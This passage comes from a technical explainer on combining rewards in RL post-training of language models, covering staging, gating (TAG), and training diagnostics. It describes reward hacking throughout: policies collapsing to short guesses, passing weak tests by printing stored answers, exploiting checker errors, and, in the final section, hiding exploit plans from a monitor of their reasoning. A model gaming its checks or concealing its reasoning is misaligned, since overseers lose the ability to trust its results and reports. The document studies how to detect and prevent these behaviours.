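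The developer must still choose a threshold for the automatic rule. It was −50 for the control tasks, but −6 or −20 for the mobile robot, depending on the algorithm. Some runs never reached the threshold, generally because they had not learned the task. With the mobile robot, the more successful algorithm switched after about 477,000 of a million steps and the other after 170,000. Freitag and colleagues suggest that switching later may have helped, although the algorithms also differ in other ways.

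GRPO has no critic, so this test does not carry over directly. Given the reason for using a partial reward early, another possible test is how many groups already contain rollouts with different outcome rewards. With eight rollouts and a yes-or-no outcome, 83% of groups contain both successes and failures once the success rate reaches 20%, so the outcome reward can give a useful signal on most prompts. The average success rate can be misleading, though, if the policy solves the easy prompts nearly every time and the hard ones never. None of these studies tested such a rule.

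During long runs, developers may watch several measurements and intervene. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in a sequence of runs. The developers tracked response length, the variety of the policy's token choices, its distance from a reference model and its scores on held-out problems to decide when to change the reward or allow longer responses. This lets developers respond to problems that nobody anticipated, but the schedule is harder to reproduce because it depends partly on human judgement.

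Whether a reward can be phased in or out gradually depends on how the run combines rewards. If the run adds them before normalizing, lowering a process reward's weight from 0.5 to 0.01 changes nothing in groups where only that reward varies. The reward stops having an effect in those groups only when its weight reaches exactly zero. Likewise, a length penalty introduced at a weight of 0.01 would act at full strength from the first update in groups where only the penalty varies. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by normalizing the process reward separately and then applying its weight, λ, so each reduction took effect.

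### Which habits outlast the reward

Any benefit from an early stage has to persist in the policy's parameters. Freitag and colleagues tested this by resetting parts of the system between the two phases. Resetting the networks substantially reduced performance, while deleting the stored experience from the first phase made little difference. The early reward had therefore helped by giving the second phase a better starting policy.

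Feng and colleagues' results also suggest that skills learned early can last through later training. Their staged model trained on route planning last but still scored 73.1% on yes/no and counting questions, compared with 67.6% for mixed training. Deng and colleagues, however, found that small models got worse at tasks they had already mastered when harder examples were introduced. Mixing in some earlier tasks would guard against this but make the order less strict.

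The video-editing runs show what remained 20 updates after the process reward had gone. The figures are averages over the test rollouts:

| Behaviour | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed process weight | Faded process weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Images viewed | 32.2 | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |
| Characters of reasoning per turn | 644 | 618 | 761 | 1,035 |
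| Rollouts cut off | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

The faded model still viewed far more images than the outcome-only model, but it nearly always finished. This would be expected from the outcome reward, since a cut-off rollout usually earns little or nothing and training therefore discourages the habits that cause it. Viewing a few extra images doesn't reduce the reward as long as the agent delivers its edit. Fading did not fully fix the problem, however, and the faded model still ran out of budget about 20 times as often as the outcome-only model.

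The longer reasoning is harder to attribute to the early reward. The process judge's input did not include the model's separate reasoning text, and the faded model produced longer reasoning than the model that kept the process reward to the end. The outcome reward may have encouraged longer reasoning once the policy had learned to inspect more footage. The table also compares final models, so some of the difference between the fixed and faded runs may come from habits that only the fixed model developed, after update 20.

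Withdrawing a reward does not always reverse the harm it caused. Wang's household agent still did worse than under ordinary GRPO after the prediction reward had faded out, and Li and colleagues' policy ended up guessing even after the auxiliary weight had fallen to zero.

GRPO can remove a habit only if some rollouts in a group depart from it and earn a different outcome reward. If 10% of rollouts use another approach, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one of them. At 1%, the share is 8%, and at 0.1% it is less than 1%. The alternative must also succeed for training to reinforce it. A developer who waits until nearly every rollout has the same bad habit may therefore remove the reward that encouraged it and see no improvement, because too few groups contain an alternative. Going back to a checkpoint from before the habit became widespread, as Zhao and colleagues did, restores some variety.

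## Paying for extra qualities only when the main task succeeds

Gating gives a response an auxiliary reward only if it has also earned the primary reward. Staging instead switches the auxiliary reward on or off for all responses at once. With gating, an eight-token wrong answer gets no reward for being short at any point in training, and the developer doesn't have to judge when the policy is ready for a brevity reward.

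### How to write a gate

The simplest gate is a threshold. Liu and colleagues make an auxiliary reward r_A depend on the primary reward r_P by replacing it with

r̃_A = r_A if r_P ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

and then combining r̃_A with r_P as usual. For a yes-or-no correctness reward, t is 1. In their programming runs, the primary reward was the share of tests that a program passed, but the length reward still required it to pass all of them.

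Another form multiplies the two rewards:

r = r_P + w·r_P·r_A

If the primary reward r_P can only be 0 or 1, multiplying the auxiliary reward by r_P gives the same total as granting it only when r_P reaches a threshold of 1. The two methods differ when r_P allows partial credit. For example, if r_P is the fraction of tests passed, a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets 90% of its auxiliary reward under multiplication but none under the threshold.

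Li and colleagues rescale the product so that its maximum is 1. They call this trust-anchored gating (TAG):

r = r_P(1 + λr_A) / (1 + λ)

The gating weight λ sets how much the auxiliary reward adds to a success. With λ = 1, the payments are:

| Response earns | Plain sum | TAG | Minimum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Auxiliary only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Primary only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
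| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards, so TAG gives the same advantages as adding a gated reward with weight λ to the correctness reward. The methods differ only if the run normalizes the two rewards separately.

### Why a guess no longer wins

The takeover theorem for the two-reward model assumes a rule that pays the same for either reward alone. TAG pays 0.5 for one and nothing for the other, so the theorem does not apply. Guessing and solving still have the same chance η of earning both rewards. When they don't, a guess now earns nothing, while a worked solution earns 1/(1 + λ) with probability ρ. Solving therefore leads on average by

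(1 − η)ρ / (1 + λ)

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the average reward is 0.505 for solving and 0.10 for guessing. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then drives the probability of solving to 1 from any starting policy that gives all three behaviours some probability, as long as ρ is above zero and η is below 1. In their calculation, a policy that started with 50% null responses, 45% solutions and 5% guesses reached 99% solutions after 395 updates. With the plain sum, the same starting policy had reached 99% guesses.

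For example, a group of eight responses might contain four wrong guesses and four attempted solutions, of which three are correct but long and one fails. With the plain sum of rewards, the guesses have a combined advantage of +1.51 and the attempted solutions −1.51. Under TAG, each correct solution gets +1.29 and every other response gets −0.77, so the combined advantage is −3.10 for the guesses and +3.10 for the attempted solutions.

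The proof still assumes that a guess and a worked solution are equally likely to earn both rewards, which can fail on questions that are easy to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a short guess is right 25% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.25 under TAG with λ = 1. A policy that reasons at length and is right 45% of the time averages only 0.225, because its right answers are too long for the brevity reward. Although gating gives no reward for short wrong answers, guessing still earns more on average in this example whenever λ is above 0.8.

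### What TAG did in mathematics and programming

Li and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main runs. With the reward for responses under 200 tokens, the results on hard mathematics problems were:

| Training | Pass@4, 1.7B | Tokens | Right and short | Pass@4, 4B | Tokens | Right and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 4.3% | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 9 | 11.9% | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
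| Minimum | 0.142 | 9 | 12.5% | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| TAG | 0.453 | 220 | 16.4% | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

TAG prevented the collapse on both models and shortened responses by 33% and 44% compared with training on correctness alone. It also lowered pass@4 by 2.8 and 5.3 points. With a single attempt, the 4B model's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.8%.

Many of the short responses were wrong, even though TAG gives no reward for short, wrong responses. On the 4B model, they made up 37% of all responses, up from 8% when only correctness was rewarded. The policy can't predict whether a response will be right, so learning to be brief on problems it can solve probably makes it brief on other problems too.

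With the reward for negative final answers, TAG did not reduce pass@4, which was 0.494 and 0.632 for the two models. The policies gave negative answers about as often as after training on correctness alone. When Li and colleagues combined rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers in one run, the plain sum left both models below 2% accuracy, while TAG kept 82% and 90% of the accuracy from correctness-only training.

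In programming with the 60-millisecond reward, TAG matched or slightly exceeded correctness-only training, with pass@4 of 0.355 and 0.595 compared with 0.325 and 0.593. Programs ran about 50 milliseconds faster on average. On the 4B model, 21.5% of programs were both correct and faster than the human solution, compared with 16.4% for correctness-only training. The plain sum already reached 20.1%, so the gate's main benefit was that the policy also kept its correct but slow programs.

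Rewarding brevity reduced accuracy much more on the Llama models. TAG's single-attempt accuracy was 65.7% on the 3B model and 62.7% on the 8B model, while training on correctness alone reached 76.6% on both. TAG's responses were about 63% shorter. On the 8B model, accuracy with the plain sum did not collapse either, staying between 55% and 62%, so the gate helped little there.

### Demanding both rewards at once

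A stricter rule uses the minimum of the two rewards, so a response is rewarded only if it is both correct and short. This rule collapsed in five of the eight settings in which Li and colleagues tested it on Qwen and Llama models.

Taking the minimum reward fails because a long correct solution earns as little as a wrong one. In the two-reward model, guessing and solving earn both rewards equally often, so the policy has no reason to prefer solving. In the experiments, guessing did better than solving under this rule. Bare guesses were right and short about 20% of the time, compared with at most 0.6% of responses before training and 11.8% of the 4B model's responses after training on correctness alone.

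TAG did better than the minimum rule on that rule's own objective, with 33.2% of the 4B model's responses both correct and short. It gives half the reward for a correct but long solution, so the policy can first learn to solve problems and then learn to shorten its solutions.

With the negative-answer reward, taking the minimum of the rewards gives a nonzero score only on the 5% of problems with a negative answer. Every rollout on the other problems scores zero, so training on them does nothing to stop the policy from answering everything with a negative number. The 4B model ended with 76% negative answers and a pass@4 of 0.051. The 1.7B model avoided this, but its pass@4 was only 0.387. The two other exceptions were the Llama models with the brevity reward, which kept 55% to 62% accuracy by reasoning within the 128-token limit.

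Using the minimum of the two rewards can work if the policy can often earn both. The DeepSeek runs that gave no reward to responses over 4,000 tokens used the same rule and kept their accuracy, although the 7B model lost accuracy on AIME under ordinary GRPO.

### A length reward for correct answers only

Liu and colleagues tested a gate on the same 7B model by paying the 4,000-token length reward only for correct answers:

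| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, and the share of AIME responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. AIME is so small that 4.6 points is between one and two problems. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 1.4 points. With GRPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy by 3.1 points but left the average unchanged, because accuracy fell by about one point on three other benchmarks.

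As expected, the policy no longer maximized the length reward at the start of training, and correctness dipped only slightly before it recovered.

The gate also made the effect of the length reward's weight more predictable. With the gate, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of responses over the length limit on both AIME and MATH. Without the gate, the share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, and under GRPO it did so only on AIME.

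A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p_long when it uses as much space as it needs and p_short when it stays within the limit. Without a gate, the short response earns more on average if the weight w exceeds p_long − p_short. With the gate, w has to exceed p_long/p_short − 1. For success rates of 60% and 50%, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and all four tested weights still favour the short response. For a hard problem with success rates of 30% and 10%, it rises from 0.2 to 2, so none of the tested weights favours the short response any longer, although all of them did without the gate. With the gate, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 changes which response earns more on any problem where the long response succeeds between 1.25 and 2 times as often as the short one.

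### Hard and soft gates

Gating can also protect a reward that comes from a fallible judge. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCode*, trained a reward model to score the reasoning that a policy writes before its program. They had a larger model write a line of reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a version with deliberate flaws, and trained the reward model to prefer the better one of each pair. The total reward for a response was

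r = format + outcome + (process score, if the program passes every test)

where the process score lies between 0 and 1. They used this to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programming problems. Its average over several benchmarks rose from 50.4% before training to 58.5%, compared with 54.9% for GRPO with only the format and outcome rewards. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over three mathematics benchmarks was 51.5% with the gated process score and 48.0% without it.

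When Fan and colleagues simply added the process score without the gate, the policy quickly learned to satisfy the judge. The score approached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 steps, while results on new problems stagnated. They also tried a soft gate, which multiplied the process score by the share of tests passed. Over 500 steps, this did better than plain addition but worse than the hard gate. A soft gate still gives most of the process score to a program that fails one test, and Fan and colleagues consider the judge's scores least reliable for wrong programs.

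*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends a soft gate instead. Verma trained a four-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Rewarding only the answer had brought limited progress, so Verma switched to a weighted sum of five components: the answer's word overlap with the correct answer (F1 score), a reward for basing the answer on the retrieved text, and penalties for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong responses. Verma doubled the length limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

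The replacement was

r = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·(sum of the other components)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The factor in front of the other components is 0 for an F1 score of 0, 0.31 for 0.5 and 0.73 for 1. Verma argues that a hard gate makes training unstable because the reward is then not differentiable. However, GRPO never differentiates the reward. It only needs a score for each response, so the practical difference is that a soft gate gives partial credit.

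Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. But in a later ablation, the agent without the gate did worse but did not collapse, so the missing gate was probably not the only cause of the original failure. The size of the improvement is also unclear, because the same final agent averaged 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another.

The gate in this formula also applies to the penalties, so a wrong answer receives no extra penalty even if the agent repeats the same search twenty times. And if the penalties exceed the grounding reward by more than 1.37, a perfect answer scores below a completely wrong one. The length penalty in *Kimi k1.5* avoids the first problem by gating only the bonus, but it still favours short wrong answers over long ones.

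### When the gate almost never opens

A gated reward has no effect in a group where every rollout fails. Such groups are common on hard problems. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured the share of prompts on which none of the sampled responses was correct:

| Model | Problems | Before training | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
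| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

On these prompts, the gate protects the policy from learning to guess, but the policy also learns nothing else from the task rewards.

The auxiliary reward can affect training only when a group has at least two correct rollouts, while the primary reward needs only one. If a group of eight has a single correct rollout, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it is short or long, so the policy can't learn from that group to prefer shorter correct rollouts. At a success rate of 5%, only 6% of groups have at least two correct rollouts, compared with 50% at a success rate of 20% and 96% at 50%.

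When the policy rarely succeeds, a gate is therefore no worse than training on correctness alone, but it can be much worse than partial credit. An auxiliary reward for meeting some of a trip's constraints, for example, could help the policy reach its first successes, but not if the policy must succeed before receiving it. Verma likewise says that gating fixes reward hacking but not a cold start, and recommends first training on example solutions, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

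For agents that fill in web forms, Verma divides the rewards into three classes:

- Rewards for valid tool calls and safe behaviour, and penalties for loops, always count.
- Progress rewards count when a program confirms that something has changed, for example that a field contains the correct value. A click alone earns nothing.
- Rewards for efficiency count only after success or confirmed progress.

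Verma gives no experimental results for this division, but other experiments used parts of it. Fan and colleagues kept the format reward outside the gate. Liu and colleagues did the same with a reward for code that runs without errors. Adding this reward to a gated length reward under GRPO cut the share of faulty programs on all four benchmarks, for example from 14.1% to 3.9% on CodeContests, and changed pass rates by −0.7 to +2.4 points. Under GDPO, pass rates fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points. A program has to run before it can pass a test, so this reward mostly supports the primary one, although a program that does nothing can also earn it.

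VeriGate handles the shut gate by reversing the condition, using scores from a process reward model only when every answer in a group is wrong. Each step in such a group gets the sum of the scores from that step onwards, normalized over all steps in the group. For groups with both right and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO. The process scores stop counting once a group contains a correct answer, so the method needs no schedule for withdrawing them. Agrawal and colleagues report average accuracy gains of about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model on six benchmarks.

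Training comes to depend on the process model's scores where they are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores. They prove that a policy gains nothing by shifting or rescaling all the summed scores in a group equally, but the proof does not cover a single response that adds steps. For example, if two failed responses score 0.5 on every step, one with two steps and the other with four, their first steps get advantages of −0.16 and +1.72. The update therefore favours the longer response although its steps are no better.

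### When every rollout succeeds

If every rollout in a group is correct, the correctness rewards cancel and GRPO compares the rollouts only by the auxiliary reward. Dividing by the standard deviation then erases the gating weight. The table shows the advantages under TAG for two groups of eight:

| Group | Rollout | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong, 2 right and long, 2 right and short | Wrong | −0.90 | −1.00 |
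| | Right, long | +0.30 | +0.90 |
| | Right, short | +1.51 | +1.09 |
| 6 right and long, 2 right and short | Right, long | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | Right, short | +1.73 | +1.73 |

Lowering λ gives short and long correct answers nearly equal advantages in the mixed group, but in the all-correct group, training discourages long answers just as strongly at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1. A developer who chose a small λ to make brevity a tie-breaker still gets a full-strength brevity reward on every problem where all the sampled answers are correct.

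The weight λ hardly mattered in practice. When Li and colleagues varied it from 0.25 to 4 on Qwen3-1.7B with the brevity reward, accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, with evaluation noise of about two points. This may be because, under TAG, λ affects only groups that contain all three kinds of response: wrong, correct but long, and correct and short.

Full strength is often harmless when every answer in the group is correct, because these are the prompts where the policy can shorten its answers with the least risk of error. Fan and colleagues count it as an advantage, since a group of correct programs would otherwise provide no training signal, and the process score still separates good reasoning from bad. But their reward model picked the better of two lines of reasoning only 62.6% of the time on their own test set, where chance is 50%. If eight correct programs have process scores between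 0.50 and 0.52, normalization scales these small differences up to full strength, whether they reflect better reasoning or noise.

Two changes to GRPO keep a small weight small. The first is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. In the all-correct group, a correct and short answer then gets an advantage of +0.375 with λ = 1 and +0.07 with λ = 0.1. The second is to normalize the gated reward separately and apply its weight afterwards, as GDPO does. With a weight of 0.1, the same answer then gets an advantage of 0.17 before the final rescaling over the batch.

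### When the primary reward is wrong

A gate depends on the developer choosing the right primary reward and on that reward being accurate. Li and colleagues chose theirs through short trial runs on each reward alone. If a wrong answer passes the check, it receives the primary reward and becomes eligible for the auxiliary ones.

Suppose a programming task has weak tests, and a policy learns to pass them by printing stored answers. In a group of four programs, one does this, one actually solves the problem but runs slowly, and two fail. If only correctness is rewarded, the first two programs both get an advantage of +1.00. Under TAG with a speed reward and λ = 1, the program that prints stored answers gets +1.51 and the real solution gets +0.30, so training now favors the exploit because it is also fast.

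Fan and colleagues found milder errors of this kind when they built their test set. Some programs passed their tests despite flawed reasoning, and others failed despite sound reasoning because of a slip such as a missing import. The gate gives the process score to the first group and withholds it from the second. Verma's F1 gate has a similar weakness, since an answer can share many words with the correct one and still be wrong.

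## Telling from a training run that a reward is being exploited

Every way of combining rewards can fail, so a developer needs to notice exploitation early enough to act. The total reward doesn't reveal it, because training raises the total whether the policy gets better at the task or finds a loophole. In Li and colleagues' runs with a brevity reward, Qwen3-4B trained on the sum of correctness and brevity ended up earning about 1.2 out of 2 per response. The same model trained on correctness alone would have scored about 0.7 on that sum. Yet the model trained on the sum gave nine-token answers and was right less than half as often as the one trained on correctness alone.

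### Before training: try each reward alone

Li and colleagues first train the starting model briefly on each reward separately, and later discard these trial models. Each trial lasts 300 steps with small batches and uses about 7.5% as much data as one of their main runs. The trials show how a policy earns each reward without interference from the others. If training on a brevity reward alone leads to bare guesses, a developer can see that by reading twenty responses.

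They also measure how far each trial moves the policy, using the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence per token. The trial model answers 256 prompts that it did not train on. For every token it writes, one computes

log(probability under the trial model / probability under the starting model)

and averages the results. The average is near zero if the starting model could easily have written the same text. It is large if the trial model now writes things that the starting model would almost never have written. A value of 0.29 means that the tokens are typically 1.3 times as probable as before, and a value of 3.47 means 32 times.

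| Model | Auxiliary reward | Divergence, auxiliary reward alone | Divergence, correctness alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Brevity | 3.47 | 0.29 | 12.0 |
| 1.7B | Negative answers | 4.25 | 0.18 | 23.4 |
| 4B | Brevity | 4.18 | 1.01 | 4.2 |
| 4B | Negative answers | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.8 |
| 1.7B | Programs under 60 ms | 0.82 | 0.069 | 11.9 |
| 1.7B | Programs under 3 ms | 1.11 | 0.069 | 16.2 |
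| 4B | Programs under 60 ms | 0.69 | 0.040 | 17.3 |
| 4B | Programs under 3 ms | 0.82 | 0.040 | 20.6 |

The auxiliary rewards moved the Qwen models 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did in mathematics, and 12 to 21 times as far in programming. Li and colleagues therefore treat the reward that moves the policy least as the primary one, which was correctness in every setting.

The direction of the KL divergence matters because the forward version is computed on text written by the starting model, which almost never contains the new behaviour. Suppose training raises some behaviour to 5% of responses and leaves the rest unchanged. If the behaviour started at 0.1%, the reverse divergence per response is 0.15 and the forward one is 0.05. If it started at one in a million, the reverse divergence rises to 0.49 but the forward one stays at 0.05. On the 4B model, the forward divergence was lower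 for brevity (0.15) than for correctness (0.68), which made brevity look safer.

A small divergence does not show that a reward is sound. In the two-reward model, the divergence of a fully learned reward is −log of the probability that the starting policy already produces the rewarded behaviour. This is 0.05 for a layout that the starting model uses 95% of the time and 2.8 for a behaviour that it shows 6% of the time, so the rule would choose the format reward as the primary one. It would also miss a loophole that the starting model already uses often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs at least one reward without a rare shortcut, and that low divergence does not guarantee agreement with what the developer wants.

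A large divergence also doesn't prove that a reward is faulty, since a reward for an unfamiliar but useful layout would change the policy a lot too. The measurements are noisy. The two correctness trials on the 4B model gave 0.52 and 1.01, so a ratio of 2.8 leaves little margin. Each trial uses only one reward, so it can't show how two rewards will interact. It also can't reveal a collapse that begins only late in a long run.

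Most developers already know which reward represents the task, so they use the trials mainly to find suspicious rewards and learn what exploitation would look like. Writing down at this stage how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter answer also helps them tell whether a later drop in accuracy is exploitation or a tradeoff they had accepted.

### During training: what to plot

A training log should contain at least the following, for the whole batch and at regular intervals for problems outside the training set:

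- the average of each reward component, before weighting
- the correlation of each component with the advantage
- response length, including the median
- the share of rollouts cut off at the token or turn limit
- a measure of quality that is not part of the reward

Averages do not show whether the same responses earn both rewards. If half of the responses are correct and half are short, the short responses could all be correct or all be wrong. With two yes-or-no rewards, all four combinations are easy to count. This count would reveal, for example, the many short wrong answers that the 4B model gave even with a gated brevity reward.

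The correlation between each reward component and the advantage shows which component most influences the update. The formula from the translation study explains where this correlation comes from, but a training script can compute it directly from the rollouts. In the earlier group of eight, with four short wrong guesses, three long correct solutions and one long failed solution, the advantage under the plain sum has a correlation of 0.38 with brevity and 0.29 with correctness. Both are positive, yet the update moves the policy towards guessing, so a positive correlation with correctness does not show that a run is safe.

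With a gated brevity reward, the same group gives correlations of 1.00 for correctness and −0.77 for brevity. The brevity correlation is negative because the correct solutions in this group happen to be long. It would be a concern only if it persisted and the developer wanted shorter answers.

A component's correlations are undefined when it does not vary. Once every response is short, the curve for brevity stops, and a developer who looks only at correlations could miss the collapse. Plotting the share of groups in which each component varies helps reveal it. The share in which brevity varies but correctness doesn't is particularly useful under GRPO, since a low brevity weight has no effect in those groups.

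Response length and truncation also need interpretation. When Singh and colleagues limited responses to 380 tokens, the limit cut off 73% of the starting model's samples, compared with 20% at 768 tokens. Every run under the tighter limit learned, in part, to finish in time. A rise in accuracy with fewer truncated responses may therefore be weak evidence of better reasoning.

The failures described so far leave different patterns in these measurements:

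| Failure | Reward components | Other measurements |
|---|---|---|
| The policy settles on an easy auxiliary reward | The auxiliary reward nears its maximum and correctness falls | Responses become alike, often very short, and correctness varies in fewer groups |
| One reward dominates because its scores vary more | That reward rises while another stalls or falls | The dominant reward has a much higher correlation with the advantage |
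| Normalization amplifies noise in a saturated reward | The saturated reward stays flat and others improve slowly | The saturated reward still has a high correlation with the advantage |
| An agent collects step rewards without finishing | The process reward rises and the outcome reward falls | Rollouts use more turns, and more of them reach the limit |
| A step reward has too much weight | Correctness falls | Token choices become more random and the policy moves far from the starting model |
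| The policy exploits errors in the checker | Every trained reward looks healthy | Only an independent check of correctness gets worse |

The answer collapse under a brevity reward is the clearest case of the first pattern. On held-out problems, the auxiliary reward rose before correctness fell. When Li and colleagues summed three rewards, the policies learned brevity first and then negative answers, so even after a run has settled with one reward taking over, another may do so later. The fourth pattern appeared in the video-editing run with a fixed process weight, which often ran out of turns or tokens.

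Some of these failures would not have shown up in response length alone. In Singh and colleagues' runs with a heavily weighted step reward, accuracy roughly halved while length stayed within 1% of that in the low-weight runs. Entropy, a measure of how random the token choices are, did show the problem. It rose from 0.21 to 0.58, compared with a rise from 0.18 to 0.20 in the low-weight runs.

None of these patterns shows up in the total reward. A gain in the brevity reward can cancel an equal loss in the correctness reward, and the total rises when the policy passes more checks, whether or not those checks are right. If the weights change during training, the scale of the total also changes, so its values at different steps are not comparable.

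The noisier a curve is, the further it should move before the developer intervenes. Li and colleagues' held-out scores vary by about 0.02, so a drop of 0.01 in a single evaluation means little. A fall of several points over consecutive evaluations, while an auxiliary reward approaches its maximum, is a good reason to stop and read the responses. If the developer has saved regular checkpoints, they can return to one from when the policy's responses still varied.

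### After training: compare with the primary reward alone

A run on the primary reward alone shows what the same training could have achieved without the auxiliary rewards. This makes it a better baseline than the untrained model, which the brevity runs showed to be a poor one. The run should start from the same model and use the same problems, token limit and amount of compute. If it scores much higher on the task, the auxiliary rewards have reduced task performance, and the developer can compare that loss with the one accepted beforehand.

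Smaller effects take more runs to detect. For each random seed, Singh and colleagues gave the methods being compared the same prompts and evaluation samples, then averaged the differences across seeds. Five seeds were enough to establish a deficit of 14.3 points, with a 95% interval from 12.7 to 16.0. For the gain of 0.8 points from choosing better training problems, they pooled 60 seeds and still got an interval from 0.4 to 1.1. A gain they had seen with six seeds on Qwen3-1.7B did not reappear with eighteen new ones. A single pair of runs is therefore enough to reveal a total collapse, but not a loss of one or two points.

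The correctness-only comparison run also needs to be well tuned. Doubling the learning rate raised the accuracy of ordinary GRPO by 1.9 points on Qwen3-0.6B and lowered it by about three points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A badly tuned comparison run could hide an accuracy loss of that size. Picking the best checkpoint of each run afterwards also biases the comparison. Singh and colleagues avoided this by using the first evaluation at or after a fixed budget.

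#### Two checkers for the same answers

The program that marks the answers can distort the comparison. Singh and colleagues' default checker looked for a final answer in a box, as is usual in mathematical text, and used the last number in the response if there was no box. Some models trained with this checker gradually stopped boxing their answers, but the change did not show up in its accuracy figures because it still accepted the unboxed answers.

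Marking the same responses with a strict checker that accepts only boxed answers revealed this drift. A model counted as having drifted when its lenient accuracy exceeded its strict accuracy by more than 10 points. This happened in as many as 49 of 408 evaluations in one study. When the affected configurations were retrained with the strict checker as the reward, none of 2,196 evaluations showed drift, and accuracy did not fall.

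Such drift can favour either side of a comparison. Suppose one run has a separate format reward and the other trains only on correctness, with a lenient checker. The second model may stop boxing its answers. A strict test will then mark its correct answers as wrong, making the combined reward look better than it is. A lenient test will ignore layout errors that would affect the software reading the answers. Scoring both models with both checkers separates the two effects. Training both with the strict checker from the start avoids the problem, as long as the starting model boxes its answers often enough to earn some reward.

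### When the checker itself is wrong

If both runs use the same faulty checker, both may exploit it, and comparing them will show nothing wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. A response was correct only if every digit was right, but the checker tested only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits but errors before them, so copying the hint always earned the reward.

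Before GRPO, the model learned from examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but would pass the checker, and 40% would fail it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's responses to new prompts passed the checker, but only 2.2% were correct. There was only one reward, so plotting the components separately would not have revealed the exploitation.

Let p be the share of responses that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct response, correctness is p(1 − q). It falls while acceptance rises if

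p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. With p at 60% and q at 50%, each additional point of acceptance adds half a point of correctness. If q rises by more than 0.83 points at the same time, the loss outweighs that gain.

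A run can pass this threshold late in training. In a simpler simulated task, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of errors among accepted responses. Correctness improved together with the reward when that share started at 10%, fell throughout when it started at 50%, and rose at first and then declined when it started at 30%. An early check of the 30% run with accurate labels would have shown correctness improving.

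They also prove that the training record alone cannot reveal such errors. Two tasks can have the same prompts and the same checker, yet every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same responses, updates and curves. An alarm based only on this record must go off equally often for both, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate, however much the developer logs.

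The plots are still useful, because the proof applies only when nobody brings in other knowledge about correctness. A developer who sees nine-token answers to hard problems is suspicious because such problems normally require longer answers, which is knowledge from outside the record. A stricter test suite, or a person who works through some of the answers, also adds outside knowledge.

Checking a random sample of the accepted responses is the most direct way to estimate how many are wrong. If 5% are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 40%, and a 95% chance requires about 300 responses. The samples should come from several points in training, since the share of errors can grow.

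Moya and colleagues also used such audits to correct the policy. Their method adds a correction to the update that makes the audited errors less likely, leaving out any part of the correction that would slow the growth in acceptance. In theory, if the audits cover all the errors, any probability that the wrong accepted responses lose goes to correct ones. Correctness on new prompts reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

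These figures come from a small model and a task whose correct answers are easy to compute, so accurate audits use almost no resources. For long proofs or large programs, checking a quarter of the accepted responses could use more resources than the rest of the training. Looking for errors takes far fewer audits than correcting them during training, and a developer who finds errors can often fix the checker instead.

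### Keeping the warning signs out of the reward

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can reveal exploitation, for example when it includes a plan to satisfy only the visible tests. If training penalizes such statements, the policy can avoid the penalty by omitting them while still taking the shortcut. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would then think exploitation had decreased, even if the policy took as many shortcuts as before.

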